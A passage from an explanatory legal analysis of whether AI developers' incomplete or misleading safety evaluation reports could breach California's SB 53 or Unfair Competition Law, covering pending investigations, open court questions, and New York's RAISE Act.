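| Letter from 15 attorneys general | The conditions of tests, with no particular statement identified |
| FTC investigation | Possibly, if marketing claims relied on tests |
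| Eight states, and Florida | Mainly no: the safety of ChatGPT for its users |
| Advocacy groups against five developers | No: they accept the companies' warnings as true |

### What no court has decided

The biggest open question is whether an incomplete evaluation report is itself a misleading statement. In the worked example, a regulator can challenge the word "cannot". If the developer had published only the table with the 10% and drawn no conclusion, the regulator would have to argue that an evaluation report implies that it includes the important evaluations.

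SB 53 partly supports that argument because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a policymaker who reads one may reasonably expect it to include any result above the threshold. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a required disclosure in *Macquarie*, and a developer would cite that decision because SB 53's ban, like the rule in that case, applies to a "statement". California's lawyers could avoid this problem by suing over the inadequate summary instead. They could also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have generally treated an omission as deceptive under that law if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the fact, and SB 53 might create that duty.

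The allegation about 27 and 80 incidents could produce the first ruling on this point. A judge, not a jury, would decide it, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Judges usually explain their decisions, so developers would learn more from the ruling than from a jury's verdict. But a trial judge's ruling wouldn't bind other courts unless an appeals court upheld it in a published opinion.

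The Midas Project's accusation raises the question of how far a developer may interpret its own framework, which none of the lawsuits seems likely to resolve. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, so the Midas Project can't sue under the Act. Until the Attorney General does, courts also won't need to decide who must prove good faith or how much testing makes a statement reasonable.

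California and OpenAI may also settle, as Cassava and the SEC did, which would leave all of these questions open. New York might then be the first to answer some of them. Once the revised RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the state's new AI office can make rules specifying which results a developer must include, without waiting for a lawsuit.
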